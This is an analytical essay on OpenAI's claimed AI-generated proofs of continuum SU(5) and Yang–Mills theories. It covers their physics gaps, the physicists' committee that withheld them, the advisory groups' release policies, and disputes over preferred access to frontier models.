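Both constructions exclude inadmissible gauge fields, which Wilson's theory allows. Lüscher argued that the exclusion makes no difference in the continuum limit, because a typical square departs from the identity by about g, which goes to zero. But rare squares also matter, as they did for Balaban's large fields. In pure SU(3) theory, each halving of the spacing lowers the weight of a square with a departure of 0.1 by only about 0.1 per cent, while the number of squares goes up 16-fold. As the spacing shrinks, the rule therefore comes to exclude almost every configuration in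 Wilson's theory. Physicists still expect the same limit, since these squares affect only the shortest distances, but that would need its own proof.

### What the continuum limit has to overcome

In the post on OpenAI's science blog, Craig called the Yang–Mills proof the missing puzzle piece, which allowed OpenAI to take the limit that the October paper had left open. But the chiral theory is harder than pure Yang–Mills theory in at least two ways that the earlier proof doesn't deal with.

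Complex weights cause the first difficulty. In pure Yang–Mills theory the weights are positive, so the average of a quantity that always lies between −1 and 1 also lies between −1 and 1, and a compactness argument can start from that bound. Without positive weights, the bound can fail. For example, if two configurations have weights 1 and −0.9, and a quantity equals 1 on the first and −1 on the second, its average is (1 + 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 19. In a large box the cancellation in the denominator can be far more severe, and any proof for the SU(5) theory has to show that this cancellation stays under control as the box grows. It is also why Witten says a computer could evaluate the theory in principle but not by Monte Carlo, the random sampling that lattice QCD relies on.

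The second difficulty is reflection positivity, the condition that keeps probabilities from being negative. In November, Lu and Shao (2026) proved in *On reflection positivity of lattice chiral fermions* that left-handed overlap fermions violate it at finite lattice spacing, in both two and four dimensions, for every reflection that respects locality.

Their argument is topological. In two dimensions, the modified handedness at each momentum p acts like a magnetic field with direction n(p), and the allowed fermion field is the lowest state of a spin in that magnetic field. As p runs over the lattice momenta, n(p) covers the sphere of directions exactly once. Reflection positivity would let one choose a non-zero state at each p so that the state varies continuously with p. No such choice exists when n(p) covers the sphere once, for much the same reason that nobody can comb the hair on a ball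 flat everywhere. The argument in four dimensions is similar, with a four-dimensional sphere.

Lu and Shao's theorem concerns free fermions, without a gauge field. They say it suggests that gauge theories built on these fermions, including Craig's, also fail the condition, but they don't prove that. They also point out that many lattice versions of QCD in everyday use violate reflection positivity and still match experiment. Their result doesn't apply to Witten's construction, which doesn't put the fermions on the lattice.

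Compactness also leaves open whether the positivity condition returns in the continuum limit. Suppose an average that should be non-negative equals −a at lattice spacing a. It is negative on every lattice, but its limit is zero, which is allowed. If the average were −0.12 at every spacing, the limit would be negative too. For pure Yang–Mills theory and QCD, Wilson's lattice satisfies the condition at every spacing, so the limit does as well. SU(5) with overlap fermions needs a separate proof that the violation vanishes in the limit.

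Craig told readers of the November post that he was thinking a lot about whether his construction has reflection positivity at finite spacing. Woit wrote that he was confused about what is known in the continuum limit, and after the release he still complained that it was hard to work out what properties the SU(5) theory has. If the manuscript does not prove reflection positivity for the limit, OpenAI has constructed a set of Euclidean averages but not yet a quantum theory. I expect the committee's assessment to depend on this more than on anything else in the SU(5) material.

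### Why SU(5)?

The proofs do not construct the Standard Model itself, because its U(1) coupling grows at short distances. At the smallest distances that colliders have probed, 1/g² for the U(1) force is about 4.7 in the normalisation that unified theories use, and each halving of the distance lowers it by about 0.036. After about 130 halvings the leading-order formula reaches zero, which means an infinite coupling. Physicists rarely worry about this because gravity should become important after fewer than 60 halvings, but a continuum limit needs infinitely many. Creutz's *The standard model on the lattice* lists the U(1) field and the Higgs field, whose coupling to itself also grows at short distances, as the remaining issue for a lattice Standard Model.

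SU(5) has a single coupling and no separate U(1). The number that controls how the coupling changes with distance was 11 for pure SU(3) theory and 7 for QCD. For SU(5), the gauge fields contribute 55/3 and each generation of fermions subtracts 4/3, so three generations give 55/3 − 4 = 43/3. A positive number means the coupling weakens at short distance, and the number would stay positive with up to 13 generations. Woit guessed in early November that OpenAI had chosen SU(5) for this reason.

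The fermions also fit SU(5). Its matrices mix five components at a time, and the smallest sets of fields they can act on include a set of five, called the 5-bar, and a set of ten, called the 10. The 5-bar holds three antiquarks, the electron and the neutrino. The 10 holds six quarks, the other three antiquarks and the positron. Together they make exactly the 15 left-handed fields of a generation. The U(1) charges listed earlier add up to zero within each set, as SU(5) requires: 3 × 2 − 2 × 3 = 0 for the 5-bar, and 6 × 1 − 3 × 4 + 6 = 0 for the 10.

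The anomalies of the 5-bar and the 10 cancel, and Witten uses this to show that the Standard Model has no hidden anomaly either. Wang and Wen had also approached the Standard Model through a larger group. Their 2018 paper, *A Non-Perturbative Definition of the Standard Models*, proposed a lattice theory with 16 fields per generation and the group Spin(10), which contains SU(5).

The drawback is that SU(5) requires extra forces. It has 24 gauge fields, while the Standard Model has 8 + 3 + 1 = 12. The other 12 turn quarks into leptons (the electron, the neutrino and their relatives) and back, which nobody has observed.

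### Does it complete the Standard Model?

Physicists use "completion" to mean a theory that remains well defined at arbitrarily short distances and reduces to the known theory at the distances experiments can reach. OpenAI's SU(5) theory may be well defined at arbitrarily short distances, but it does not reduce to the Standard Model at the distances experiments can reach.

When Sheldon Glashow and Howard Georgi proposed SU(5) unification in 1974, they included two sets of Higgs fields. One makes the 12 extra gauge fields extremely heavy, leaving the Standard Model's forces. The other acts as the ordinary Higgs field, giving mass to the carriers of the weak force, the quarks and the electron. According to Woit, OpenAI's theory has neither set, and the manuscript contains nothing about either kind of symmetry breaking. Without them, all 24 gauge fields act with the same strength. The electron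 belongs to the same set of five particles as three antiquarks and feels the same strong force as they do, so the theory has no ordinary electrons, atoms or light. Woit concluded that OpenAI's description of the theory was "simply fraudulent".

OpenAI's phrase is partly defensible. At distances much shorter than the one at which the symmetry breaks, the masses of the extra fields hardly matter, and the full theory's gauge fields and fermions behave much like those in OpenAI's theory. 字母榜 described the result on 27 October as a grand unified theory that can describe the Standard Model at extremely small scales. But the Higgs fields are still part of the full theory at short distances, with couplings of their own.

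Adding the Higgs fields to the proof would also be difficult. They lower the running coefficient only from 43/3 to 40/3, so the gauge coupling would still weaken, but their coupling to themselves is a problem. Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin proved in 2021 that a single field of this kind, on its own in four dimensions, has only non-interacting continuum limits. Gauge fields can prevent this in some models, but minimal SU(5) is not known to be one of them.

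Experiments have already ruled out Georgi and Glashow's version, minimal SU(5). Its extra gauge fields allow a proton to decay into a positron and a pion. The heavier these fields are, the longer the proton lives, but the measured strengths of the three forces largely determine how heavy they can be. Minimal SU(5) predicts a lifetime of no more than about 10³² years. With that lifetime, roughly 70 of the 7 × 10³³ protons in the water tank of Japan's Super-Kamiokande detector should decay each year. Physicists have found no convincing case there, which puts the lifetime for this decay above 2 × 10³⁴ years. Versions of SU(5) with additional fields can survive this limit.

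The limit on proton decay does not apply to OpenAI's theory, which has no protons like ours. Woit's remark that experiments ruled out SU(5) long ago applies to the theory with symmetry breaking. His objection that the Higgs fields are missing is more basic.

| Theory | Gauge fields | Higgs fields | Do all gauge couplings weaken at short distance? | Existence proof from OpenAI | Agrees with experiment |
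|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCD | 8 | No | Yes | Yes, assessment incomplete | Yes, for the strong force |
| SU(5) without Higgs fields | 24 | No | Yes | Yes, assessment incomplete | No |
| Minimal SU(5) | 24 | Yes | Yes | No | No, protons would decay too fast |
| Standard Model | 12 | Yes | No, U(1) grows | No | Yes |

Craig's wording in the OpenAI post is better than the October announcement's. It describes only a unified theory with the Standard Model's gauge fields and fermions, which is accurate and doesn't imply that the theory includes the Higgs field. Readers couldn't tell from the announcement that the "completion" left out the Higgs, which physicists spent decades looking for. KITP repeated the phrase "completions of the Standard Model" in its summary of the committee's first statement.

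"Fraudulent" implies an intention to deceive, and Woit offers no direct evidence of one. Whoever wrote the announcement may have used "completion" loosely to mean a theory whose gauge group and fermions include the Standard Model's. But OpenAI had the manuscript and could have written "SU(5) without a Higgs field" just as briefly. The company published Craig's more careful description on its site on 15 November, but it is not known to have corrected the original phrase or replied to Woit.

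## Was it right to withhold the proofs?

Outsiders could not test OpenAI's claim of "completion of the Standard Model" until 25 November, a month after OpenAI published it. The committee's critics consider that delay the main harm of its decision. The committee stopped withholding material on 25 November but still defended having done so. Douglas and colleagues wrote that there were "good arguments on both sides".

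### The case for checking first

The committee begins its defence by noting that OpenAI's claim was unexpected and unsolicited. It wanted a policy it could apply to anyone who approached it this way. Most people who send physicists a solution to a famous problem are wrong, and a Nobel laureate who passes one on gives it credibility it may not deserve. The committee therefore thought it had to check the claim before distributing it.

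Lean had checked the proof, but it could not check whether the theorem was the one OpenAI had announced, which Douglas and colleagues call the hard question. OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly weaker than the one announced. If the committee had released the code on the first day, readers would have had a valid proof of the weaker theorem and no warning about the difference.

OpenAI's October release of 722 mathematics papers shows what can go wrong without such a check. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, a guest post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog, found "some tremendous ideas" in the papers. But Calegari called them "atrociously written", complained that they violated mathematicians' expectations about attribution, and noted that some were wrong. The committee hoped to do better and, as 4 gravitons wrote in early November, planned to check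 the result and write a decent explanation before releasing it.

Checking a theorem takes much less time than explaining its proof, though. The check of the pure Yang–Mills code took about two weeks. *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (Lausson, 2026) reports that the committee gave notice on Monday 9 November and was putting the code on GitHub the next day, 15 days after OpenAI's announcement. Explaining 1,147 pages well could take years. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, about 70 pages long, in 2002 and 2003, and the teams that worked through it did not finish their complete accounts until 2006.

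In their defence of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues argue only for a "short, fixed period" of delay to check the material, so that it can come out together with an account of what it establishes. Their original plan set no date for releasing the manuscript. One can accept this argument and still think that the committee held the manuscript too long.

The committee also compares its delay to the one at arXiv, the online archive where physicists post papers before peer review. Moderators there hold submissions for a few days, and the committee says its own questions are harder and need more time. That may justify two weeks instead of three days. But arXiv's moderators only check that a paper is on topic and looks like serious scholarship, and its authors can post it on their own websites in the meantime. Unlike the moderators, the committee also plans to write the follow-up paper itself.

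### AGMAI's case for release

AGMAI had worked out a different policy for mathematics a month earlier. Its nine members include Martin Hairer, who works on rigorous constructions of quantum field theories, and Edward Witten, Jaffe's co-author on the Clay problem. So both groups included people who understood the Yang–Mills problem very well.

OpenAI first approached some of the nine about an external advisory board, but they set up an independent group, AGMAI, instead. Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that nobody else takes part in the group's conversations and that its members have signed nothing limiting what they can say in public, apart from confidentiality requirements. OpenAI's post *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (21 September) describes the group's role as guiding how the company reviews and communicates its results. AGMAI can only advise,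 whereas the physicists' committee could decide when others saw the proofs.

AGMAI asked mathematicians how a company should release AI-generated results and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published on 29 September, recommends that a mathematician who fully understands a result follow the usual route of a preprint, peer review and talks. If nobody understands the result yet, as with the Yang–Mills manuscript, AGMAI wants the company to release it as soon as possible and to pay for the work of understanding it, without directing that work.

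AGMAI does say that some preparation is needed before a release, but that the company should do it. The company should search the literature for ideas related to the proof's and cite the papers that introduced them, even if its model found the ideas independently. It should also have a model rewrite the proof in the style of an ordinary mathematics paper, and publish the prompts, the time taken and the estimated cost. On this view, OpenAI should have added the missing citations before sending the proof to anyone, and the public had no reason to wait while five theorists looked for them.

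AGMAI recommends formal proofs wherever possible, but if formalisation would cause an unacceptable delay, it recommends that the company publish the paper and state how much of it has been formalised. OpenAI instead kept the Yang–Mills proof private while it produced a Lean version. AGMAI doesn't specify how long a delay is unacceptable, so OpenAI could argue that it had complied.

Within about a day of OpenAI's announcement, AGMAI called for the immediate release of the Yang–Mills material. Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted the key passage on 27 October. AGMAI expressed great respect for the scientists OpenAI had chosen, but wrote that understanding should develop "in the open, with everyone given the same access". OpenAI had said it was waiting for the Lean version, which by its own account was now complete, so AGMAI saw "no scientific reason" for further delay.

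This removes OpenAI's reason for waiting, at least for pure Yang–Mills theory. (OpenAI had not reported a finished Lean version of the QCD or SU(5) proofs, but under AGMAI's September advice it could have released those proofs and stated their status.) It doesn't address the committee's reason, because a complete Lean proof can still prove the wrong theorem, but AGMAI's general principle suggests an answer. If deciding whether a formal statement captures Yang–Mills theory needs human judgement, it helps to have more people examine it, and more than five people in the world are qualified to do so.

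Physicists objected too. In mid-November, soon after the Lean release, what Woit calls "a large group of prominent theorists" published a statement criticising the practice of keeping results like this one from the public. Woit doesn't say what else they asked for or name the signatories, so it's hard to tell how much of the field they represent. The statement of 25 November acknowledges the controversy but doesn't mention the theorists.

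### Could anyone challenge OpenAI's claims?

Woit objects mainly that news reports repeated OpenAI's claims for a month while people who knew the subject could not find out what those claims were based on. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he calls the secrecy "a great way to further the publicity stunt" and suggests that it helped OpenAI prepare to sell shares to the public. The day after the Lean release, Woit had asked the committee to explain publicly that the announcement was misleading, release everything it held and disband. The committee has released everything it held, but it has not given the public explanation or disbanded.

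The timing of Woit's own criticisms is good evidence for this complaint. Woit could not apply the Clay footnote on compactness to OpenAI's proof until the Lean code was public, and could not confirm that the Higgs field was missing until the manuscript was released. Whether or not Woit's conclusions are right, informed public argument about both claims began almost as soon as the documents appeared.

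The committee could have prevented much of this harm without releasing any proofs. A theorem's statement is far shorter than its proof, and publishing the statement in October would have let outsiders see what OpenAI was claiming. It would also have brought the committee help in deciding whether this was the right theorem, the question it found hardest. One sentence would have been enough for the "completion of the Standard Model". The committee's statement of 25 November still doesn't discuss OpenAI's wording.

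Withholding the proofs also did not keep the committee's reputation out of the matter. The 4 gravitons post describes OpenAI's approach to Gross as an attempt to win approval from someone many theorists consider a pillar of their community. OpenAI announced that Gross would lead the group studying the result. Many readers would have taken that as a sign that the result was sound, before anyone on the committee had finished checking it.

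The committee deserves credit for publishing its findings about the weak theorem and the missing citations, which OpenAI had no interest in making public.

### Announcing before releasing

Checking a proof before releasing it and announcing it before releasing it are separate decisions, though people on both sides often treat them as one. Few mathematicians would object to the check alone, since they routinely show new proofs to a few colleagues before posting them. If OpenAI had quietly sent its files to the committee in September, the same two or three weeks of checking would have misled nobody, because there would have been no public claim to test.

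Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a famous precedent for announcing first. He announced it in June 1993 and kept the manuscript private while a handful of referees read it. They found a serious gap. Wiles still didn't release the manuscript, although some mathematicians wanted to see it, and he repaired the proof with Richard Taylor in September 1994. For several months in 1993, the public believed the theorem was proved when it wasn't. But Wiles had spent seven years on the problem, and many mathematicians thought he deserved some time to finish. Nobody on the committee had a comparable claim to OpenAI's proof.

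An early announcement also helps a company claim priority. The 4 gravitons post notes that OpenAI's timeline puts its result before Alpöge and Sussman posted their own Yang–Mills work online. By announcing its dates but not its proofs, OpenAI claimed to have been first without revealing its method to competitors. A company that wants only to protect its priority while its proofs are being checked can do so more quietly by publishing a cryptographic hash of the files, a short string of characters that reveals nothing about their contents but can later prove that the company already had them.

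OpenAI bears most of the responsibility for the order of events. It chose when to announce, and its announcement shows that it knew the physicists would hold the proofs back. It isn't known whether the committee asked OpenAI to wait until the check was done. With the Exponential Time Hypothesis, OpenAI announced a result and enlisted experts without keeping the proof from everyone else, though that proof was probably easier to check.

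### Credit for understanding

The committee's most contentious rule was about credit. Its members gave up any claim to credit for the AI models' discoveries, but the rules, as Woit quotes them, provided that the group "should receive recognition for the understanding they develop" and for the write-ups and other materials its members produced.

The rule sounds reasonable on its own. Turning 1,147 pages of AI-written argument into something a physicist can learn from is real intellectual work, and universities have seldom rewarded it. Calegari compares the situation to the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is spread over many long papers. Daniel Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon set out to write a revised proof, and Calegari thinks mathematics needs similar efforts now. Calegari also wants departments to hire people who explore what an AI proof has skipped.

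Other mathematicians had similar ideas. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) records the recommendations of 32 mathematicians who met on 22 and 23 October, just before OpenAI's announcement. They recommended that universities change their incentives as the value of different kinds of scholarly work shifts, and that large collaborations credit their participants.

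Woit objected that the members wanted this recognition for understanding they had gained from a secret document, while nobody else could compete for it. They also controlled when others could start competing. Each extra week of secrecy made it more likely that one of them would be the first to explain the proof, which gave them a reason to delay even if none of them acted on it. Journals face the same conflict when they send an unpublished paper to a referee, and they usually forbid referees to use the work in their own research before it is published. The committee's first statement instead described plans to explore, before others had the manuscript, how the proof could advance physics and mathematics.

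Recognition for explaining a proof does not depend on exclusive access to it. In Perelman's case, every team could download the same preprints on the day they appeared, and the mathematicians who wrote the best-known accounts are still recognised for them. Exclusive access would also harm people early in their careers the most. All five members of the committee are well established, whereas a postdoc could make a reputation with the first clear account of how the proof works. The mathematicians at the Harvard summit made students and early-career researchers one of their top priorities for similar reasons.

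The same concern applies to the AI models that produce the proofs. As the mathematician Matteo Capucci (2026) summarised it, part of AGMAI's September advice was that AI companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to their best models.

### What AI agents made of the Lean code

For pure Yang–Mills theory, early access was less useful than one might expect. The committee had the manuscript to itself for 30 days, but for the second half of that time other groups could use AI agents to write similar documents from the Lean code. Woit reports that they began within hours of the code's release.

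This is possible because Lean code contains a proof's whole logical structure. Every lemma has an exact statement, and Lean can list the earlier results that its proof uses. An agent can start from the main theorem, describe in ordinary language what each lemma behind it establishes, and continue down to textbook facts. Readers who doubt a description can compare it with the formal statement. The code is less useful for learning why a step was a good idea or which paper it came from. The manuscript may explain more of the reasoning, but the committee's finding about missing credit suggests it would not have been a reliable guide to the sources.

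After 10 November, withholding the manuscript achieved very little. The committee could no longer keep unchecked explanations from circulating, because other people were already writing them, and its members were no longer the only ones who could study the argument. Woit concluded that the committee's plan to keep the manuscript secret while its members explained it "makes no sense".

Woit doesn't assess how good the new explanations were, and an AI-written account of an AI-written proof may be no easier to read than the original. But if physicists need months to understand the argument properly, a head start of a few weeks wouldn't have decided who understood it first.

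The committee kept its full head start on the QCD and SU(5) proofs, which had no public code. There is little sign that the members benefited from it. Their statement of 25 November mentions checks, assessments and plans for meetings, but no new results built on the proofs. But under the original plan, the head start would have lasted until they had finished their own account. The critics' worry about unfair advantage was reasonable when the committee published its rules on 3 November, even though the advantage was small in the end.

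### Who should set the delay

In the statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues conceded that a policy of delay "should not be set by the group that applies it". This concession addresses the objection about conflicting interests, because under an outside policy the people who hold a proof would no longer decide how long to withhold it. Douglas and colleagues still recommend a short check, and they did not concede that any member had delayed for personal advantage.

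They want physicists to settle the policy in an open discussion, preferably under a professional society. On 25 November they wrote that this discussion had not yet happened, but did not name a society or suggest a date.

Mathematicians had started discussing such questions earlier. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) raised questions of authorship, credit and open access to research tools on 10 September, soon after OpenAI first announced its Navier–Stokes proof. AGMAI published its recommendations, which drew on a survey, only eight days after it introduced itself. At the Harvard summit, one working group dealt with how mathematicians evaluate, produce and disseminate research, and another with collaboration between universities and AI companies. Physicists had no agreed policy when OpenAI approached Gross, so five people had to devise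 one.

The mathematicians' experience also shows that an agreed policy can do little if a company ignores it. OpenAI released its 722 papers a week after AGMAI published its advice. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) accused OpenAI of ignoring AGMAI's central premise, that companies should not test advanced problems on internal models.

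A physics society could set rules for physicists who agree to check a company's proofs, though it could not stop OpenAI from announcing what it likes. The rules might fix the length of the delay, require the exact theorem to be public from the first day, and bar the checkers from using the material in their own research until everyone has it. The society might also tell physicists to decline the job if the company intends to announce the result before they have finished checking it.

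## Who is seeking preferred access to frontier models?

Any rules for physicists who check a company's proofs will have to account for physicists who work for that company. All six organisers of the AI conference that KITP hosted in October had positions at OpenAI. In November, Woit passed on hearsay that the conference had led to a small, secret group of theorists who wanted better models and more computing power than their colleagues could get. The Alignment Institute for Fundamental Science (AIFS) has since gone public, and Woit identifies it as the same group.

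AIFS, which wants to use AI for new research, is a different group from the Shepherding Committee, whose five members handled OpenAI's proofs. The two are easy to confuse because Woit wrote about both in one post, but he doesn't report that anyone belongs to both.

### The conference in Santa Barbara

The week-long conference ended on Friday 23 October. Its web page, KITP's *Intermediate-Scale AI for Physics*, gives the aim as dialogue among theoretical physicists and between them and the frontier labs (the companies that build the most capable AI models). The coordinators were Nathaniel Craig of the University of California, Santa Barbara; Xiao-Liang Qi and Eva Silverstein of Stanford; Andrew Strominger and Xi Yin of Harvard; and Dan Roberts, a physicist at OpenAI, which the page doesn't mention.

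Woit describes a video of the conference introduction in which Craig briefly explained that Roberts was an OpenAI employee and the other five were visiting scientists there. Craig added that "this is not an OpenAI program". Woit found no other public mention of these ties.

Craig's remark may be accurate, because KITP hosted the event and nothing shows that OpenAI paid for it or chose the speakers. But the stated aim was dialogue with frontier labs in general, and every organiser had a tie to the same lab. Readers could not have learned this from the web page alone.

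It was also hard to learn about the conference beforehand. Woit found an archived copy of the page from before the event, which listed no speakers, schedule or way to register. As far as Woit could tell, KITP never included the conference in its list of forthcoming events. A later post calls it invitation-only. KITP posted the schedule and some of the videos at the start of November, more than a week after the conference ended.

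The videos leave out the sessions outsiders had most reason to want to see. Craig told the audience that KITP's policy was not to record discussions. By Woit's count, the schedule had two group sessions called "panels", which KITP recorded, and six called "discussions", which it did not. The sessions on relations between theorists and the labs were all discussions. Only one single-speaker talk was by an OpenAI employee, and it was also called a "discussion" and has no video.

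Woit then checked the schedules of the previous ten KITP conferences. Several had discussion sessions, and KITP had posted video of every one. So if KITP has a policy against recording discussions, it hadn't been following it. KITP may still have had an innocent reason for turning the cameras off, since people talk more freely about employers and unfinished ideas off camera. But the public has no record of what the labs and the theorists said to each other. The Simons Center at Stony Brook held a one-day programme on mathematics, physics and AI a week later and posted its videos.

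Woit also thinks money is part of the story. According to one source, OpenAI research scientists at a certain level earn an average of $1.45 million a year, and Woit had reliably heard of at least one package of $2 million for a mathematician or physicist. Those figures are for employees, but five of the six organisers were visitors. Woit has no figures for visitors' pay, so the statement that all six were "very likely" being paid a lot is a guess.

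Yin, one of the five, was at OpenAI only briefly and announced a departure "to pursue a new direction" shortly after the schedule appeared. Woit wondered whether this meant a job at another company, because Yin had called the OpenAI position "my first corporate job".

### Did the organisers know about the proofs?

OpenAI announced its physics proofs on the Monday after the conference. Woit infers that the organisers knew about the announcement in advance and kept it secret so that OpenAI would get more attention. Woit bases this on the dates and on where the organisers worked, and quotes nobody who says so.

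The first half of the claim is plausible, because OpenAI had already had the Yang–Mills and QCD proofs for about a month when the conference began. Craig is the organiser most likely to have known, because OpenAI's SU(5) proof uses the kind of lattice fermions that Craig had been working on at the company. The evidence is weaker for the other organisers. Companies often keep unannounced results from most of their staff, and a visitor who works on black holes may not have heard about a proof in constructive field theory.

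The second half concerns motive, and the organisers' silence may have an ordinary explanation. People who work at AI companies normally sign confidentiality agreements, so the organisers would have had to keep quiet whether or not they cared about publicity.

If they did know, though, the others in the sessions on theorists and the labs would have been discussing how labs and physicists should work together without knowing about the most important example. One lab was about to claim a major result in quantum field theory and hand the proof to five theorists.

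### From a Slack channel to an institute

Woit writes "I've been hearing some odd things" about the access group and names no source. He heard that the conference led to a small group of US theorists who work on quantum gravity (the attempt to reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics) and quantum field theory. By this account, the group had a channel on the messaging service Slack and was in the process of getting preferred access to models and computing power from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A committee was considering whom to admit from abroad, and the group meant to open up to many more people in the long run.

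Some time later Woit added an update. The group now had a name, AIFS, and a website with a mission statement, though its members were still anonymous. According to the passages Woit quotes, AIFS is building "a collaborative platform" to give researchers resources and support for new ways of working. It describes itself as a pilot on quantum gravity and "the mysteries of strongly interacting quantum field theory", and intends eventually to provide "broad access to AI resources". (In AI research, "alignment" usually means making AI systems do what people intend. Nothing in the quoted mission is about that.)

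In a second update, Woit linked to a fuller description and reported that the members were mostly string theorists and the advisory board was made up entirely of senior string theorists. He had also heard that AIFS planned to obtain compute worth tens of millions of dollars, which physicists would use through a "Virtual Lab" controlled by AIFS. A fairly small group would get access first, and the wider theory community would get it later.

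| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| A small group works on quantum gravity and quantum field theory | AIFS's description of its pilot |
| It intends to open up later | AIFS's promise of broad access |
| It wants AI resources for its members | AIFS's mission, which is to offer such resources |
| It came out of the KITP conference | Woit's unnamed sources |
| It had a Slack channel | Woit's unnamed sources |
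| Only US theorists could join at first | Woit's unnamed sources |
| It was seeking preferred access from three named labs | Woit's unnamed sources |
| It plans to get compute worth tens of millions of dollars | Woit's unnamed sources |

The claim that AIFS is the group in the original hearsay comes from Woit, but the two match closely. Woit described a small group with two particular research interests and a plan to expand, and soon afterwards an institute appeared with the same interests and plan. This suggests that Woit's sources knew something about the group, which makes their other claims more believable but doesn't confirm them.

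The claim about the labs is the least settled, because Woit's account of it changed. His original post lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The update about the tens of millions of dollars mentions Google, DeepMind and Anthropic but not OpenAI. OpenAI may have dropped out or never been involved, or Woit may have left it out of the update. If AIFS is getting its compute from OpenAI's competitors, it is not an extension of OpenAI's work with the KITP organisers.

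Secrecy was a fair complaint at the start but is less so now. Outsiders can question an institute with a public name, a mission statement and a known advisory board, which they can't do with a private Slack channel.

Woit's remark that the board's members are not known for expertise in AI should be read with some caution, because he has criticised string theory for decades and would probably object to any board of string theorists. But the board's composition matters if it influences who gets the compute. "Strongly interacting quantum field theory" covers QCD, which lattice physicists and mathematical physicists also study, often with quite different ideas about which problems are worth funding. A board drawn from one school could unintentionally favour that school's problems.

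### What other physicists can get

Ordinary researchers can also get access to frontier models. On 29 July, OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) offered 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers free access to ChatGPT. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) adds that the offer ran through 2027, covered OpenAI's most advanced models, including GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and let each recipient invite four collaborators from the same institution.

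By 10 August OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications, for as many as 65,000 seats including collaborators. It decided to start with 10,000 seats and choose the recipients by lottery. If every applicant was eligible and had a full team of five, fewer than one in six received a seat.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* raised the company's target to 200,000 researchers worldwide and offered 50,000 new grants, first come, first served, from 23 November. Each grant covers the recipient and up to two collaborators, so this round could reach 150,000 people. But they get ChatGPT Plus, an ordinary consumer subscription that costs about $20 a month. OpenAI says participants can use its frontier models, but heavy users quickly reach the limits of Plus.

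OpenAI also has a commercial reason to be generous. Its *Science* page lists the expansion next to a survey of how more than 1,800 scientists use ChatGPT, one day after the launch of a blog that promotes scientific work done with OpenAI's models.

Having only ordinary access hurts theorists more on some problems than on others. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test that Suvrat Raju, a theorist in Bengaluru, built with colleagues. They collected problems that physicists had solved but never published, each about a day's work for a top expert in the field. In September the leading models could solve about 60 per cent of them. Soon afterwards GPT-6 Astra appeared to solve nearly 90 per cent, and when Raju's team showed it the official solutions to the rest, it found subtle errors in them. Correcting these errors raised its score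 to 49 out of 50. Each right answer took a single prompt and, on average, less than $3 of compute.

For calculations of this kind, preferred access would hardly help, since a model already on sale gets nearly all of them right for less than the price of lunch. Witten's note on chiral fermions suggests the same. It offered a simpler alternative to the construction that Craig had worked out inside OpenAI, and Witten credited Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, with technical help. (Few people can make as much of such help as Witten, of course.)

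Nobody knows in advance which approach to an open problem will work, so it helps to be able to try many and let the models run for a long time. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Kagan-Kans that he keeps AI agents running practically 24 hours a day. He uses a high-tier ChatGPT subscription that OpenAI gives him free because the company likes to see physicists using its models. So OpenAI already gives some theorists better access than others, at its own discretion and without any public process. AIFS would at least make such arrangements visible.

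Neither the free programme nor Karch's subscription is a substitute for working at a lab. Hammersley (2026) argues in *Frontier models, transparency and trust; a new golden age in research…for some?* that only a select few have the best models and the tools and compute to exploit them, and that these people often work for the companies. The paper's example is Levent Alpöge, who was working at Anthropic in July when he used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about polynomial equations. Other mathematicians confirmed the result within a day. The case doesn't prove that Alpöge needed anything unavailable to outsiders, and Hammersley acknowledges that private laboratories such as Bell Labs have produced important research before. OpenAI's mathematics papers of 6 October are a clearer case, because they came from an unreleased model that nobody outside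 OpenAI could use at the time.

OpenAI wrote in July that a handful of companies and rich laboratories should not keep the gains from frontier AI to themselves. Its academic programme makes its released models widely available but doesn't narrow the gap that Hammersley describes. AIFS might narrow that gap for its members if "preferred access" includes models that are not yet on sale. Woit doesn't make clear in his posts whether the term includes them.

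### Why some theorists wanted the labs out of the room

The schedule of the KITP conference described some panels as "academics only". Woit later reported, again without naming a source, that many participants were afraid to discuss their ideas in front of people connected to the labs. They feared the labs would steal the ideas and develop them with better models and more compute than the participants had.

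Physicists have always worried about being scooped, but a rival used to need months to turn someone else's idea into a paper. According to Kagan-Kans, a physicist in Turkey wrote in October that Claude Opus 5.5 had taken 10 hours to recreate the core of a PhD thesis that had taken a year and 500 pages of hand calculation. (The model may have learned from published versions of the work, so this is weaker evidence than Raju's test.) If a calculation costs $3 and takes an afternoon, most of the value lies in knowing which calculation to do, and a speaker reveals that in the first few minutes of a talk.

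OpenAI's mathematics papers made the worry more concrete, because its model had needed only simple prompts to produce them. A company that works this way needs only a well-chosen question, not a deep understanding of a physicist's idea, and many such questions come up in conference discussions.

Woit reports the fear that labs will take physicists' ideas, but no case in which one did. In October, he also asked whether Astra had got some of its mathematical proofs from mathematicians' private work, and left the question open. OpenAI's academic programme gives partial protection because, by default, OpenAI does not train its models on data that participants share through it. This covers what a physicist types into ChatGPT, but not what a company's employee hears at a conference.

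The "academics only" rule seems hard to apply consistently, because five of the six organisers were both professors and visiting scientists at OpenAI. All six organisers would have had to leave the room if the rule excluded everyone connected to a lab, but admitting those five as professors would not have protected the participants from what they feared. Woit does not report which happened.

Closing the sessions also disadvantaged physicists who weren't invited, since they could neither attend nor watch a recording. They lacked access that the conference's participants had, much as the participants lacked access that the labs had.

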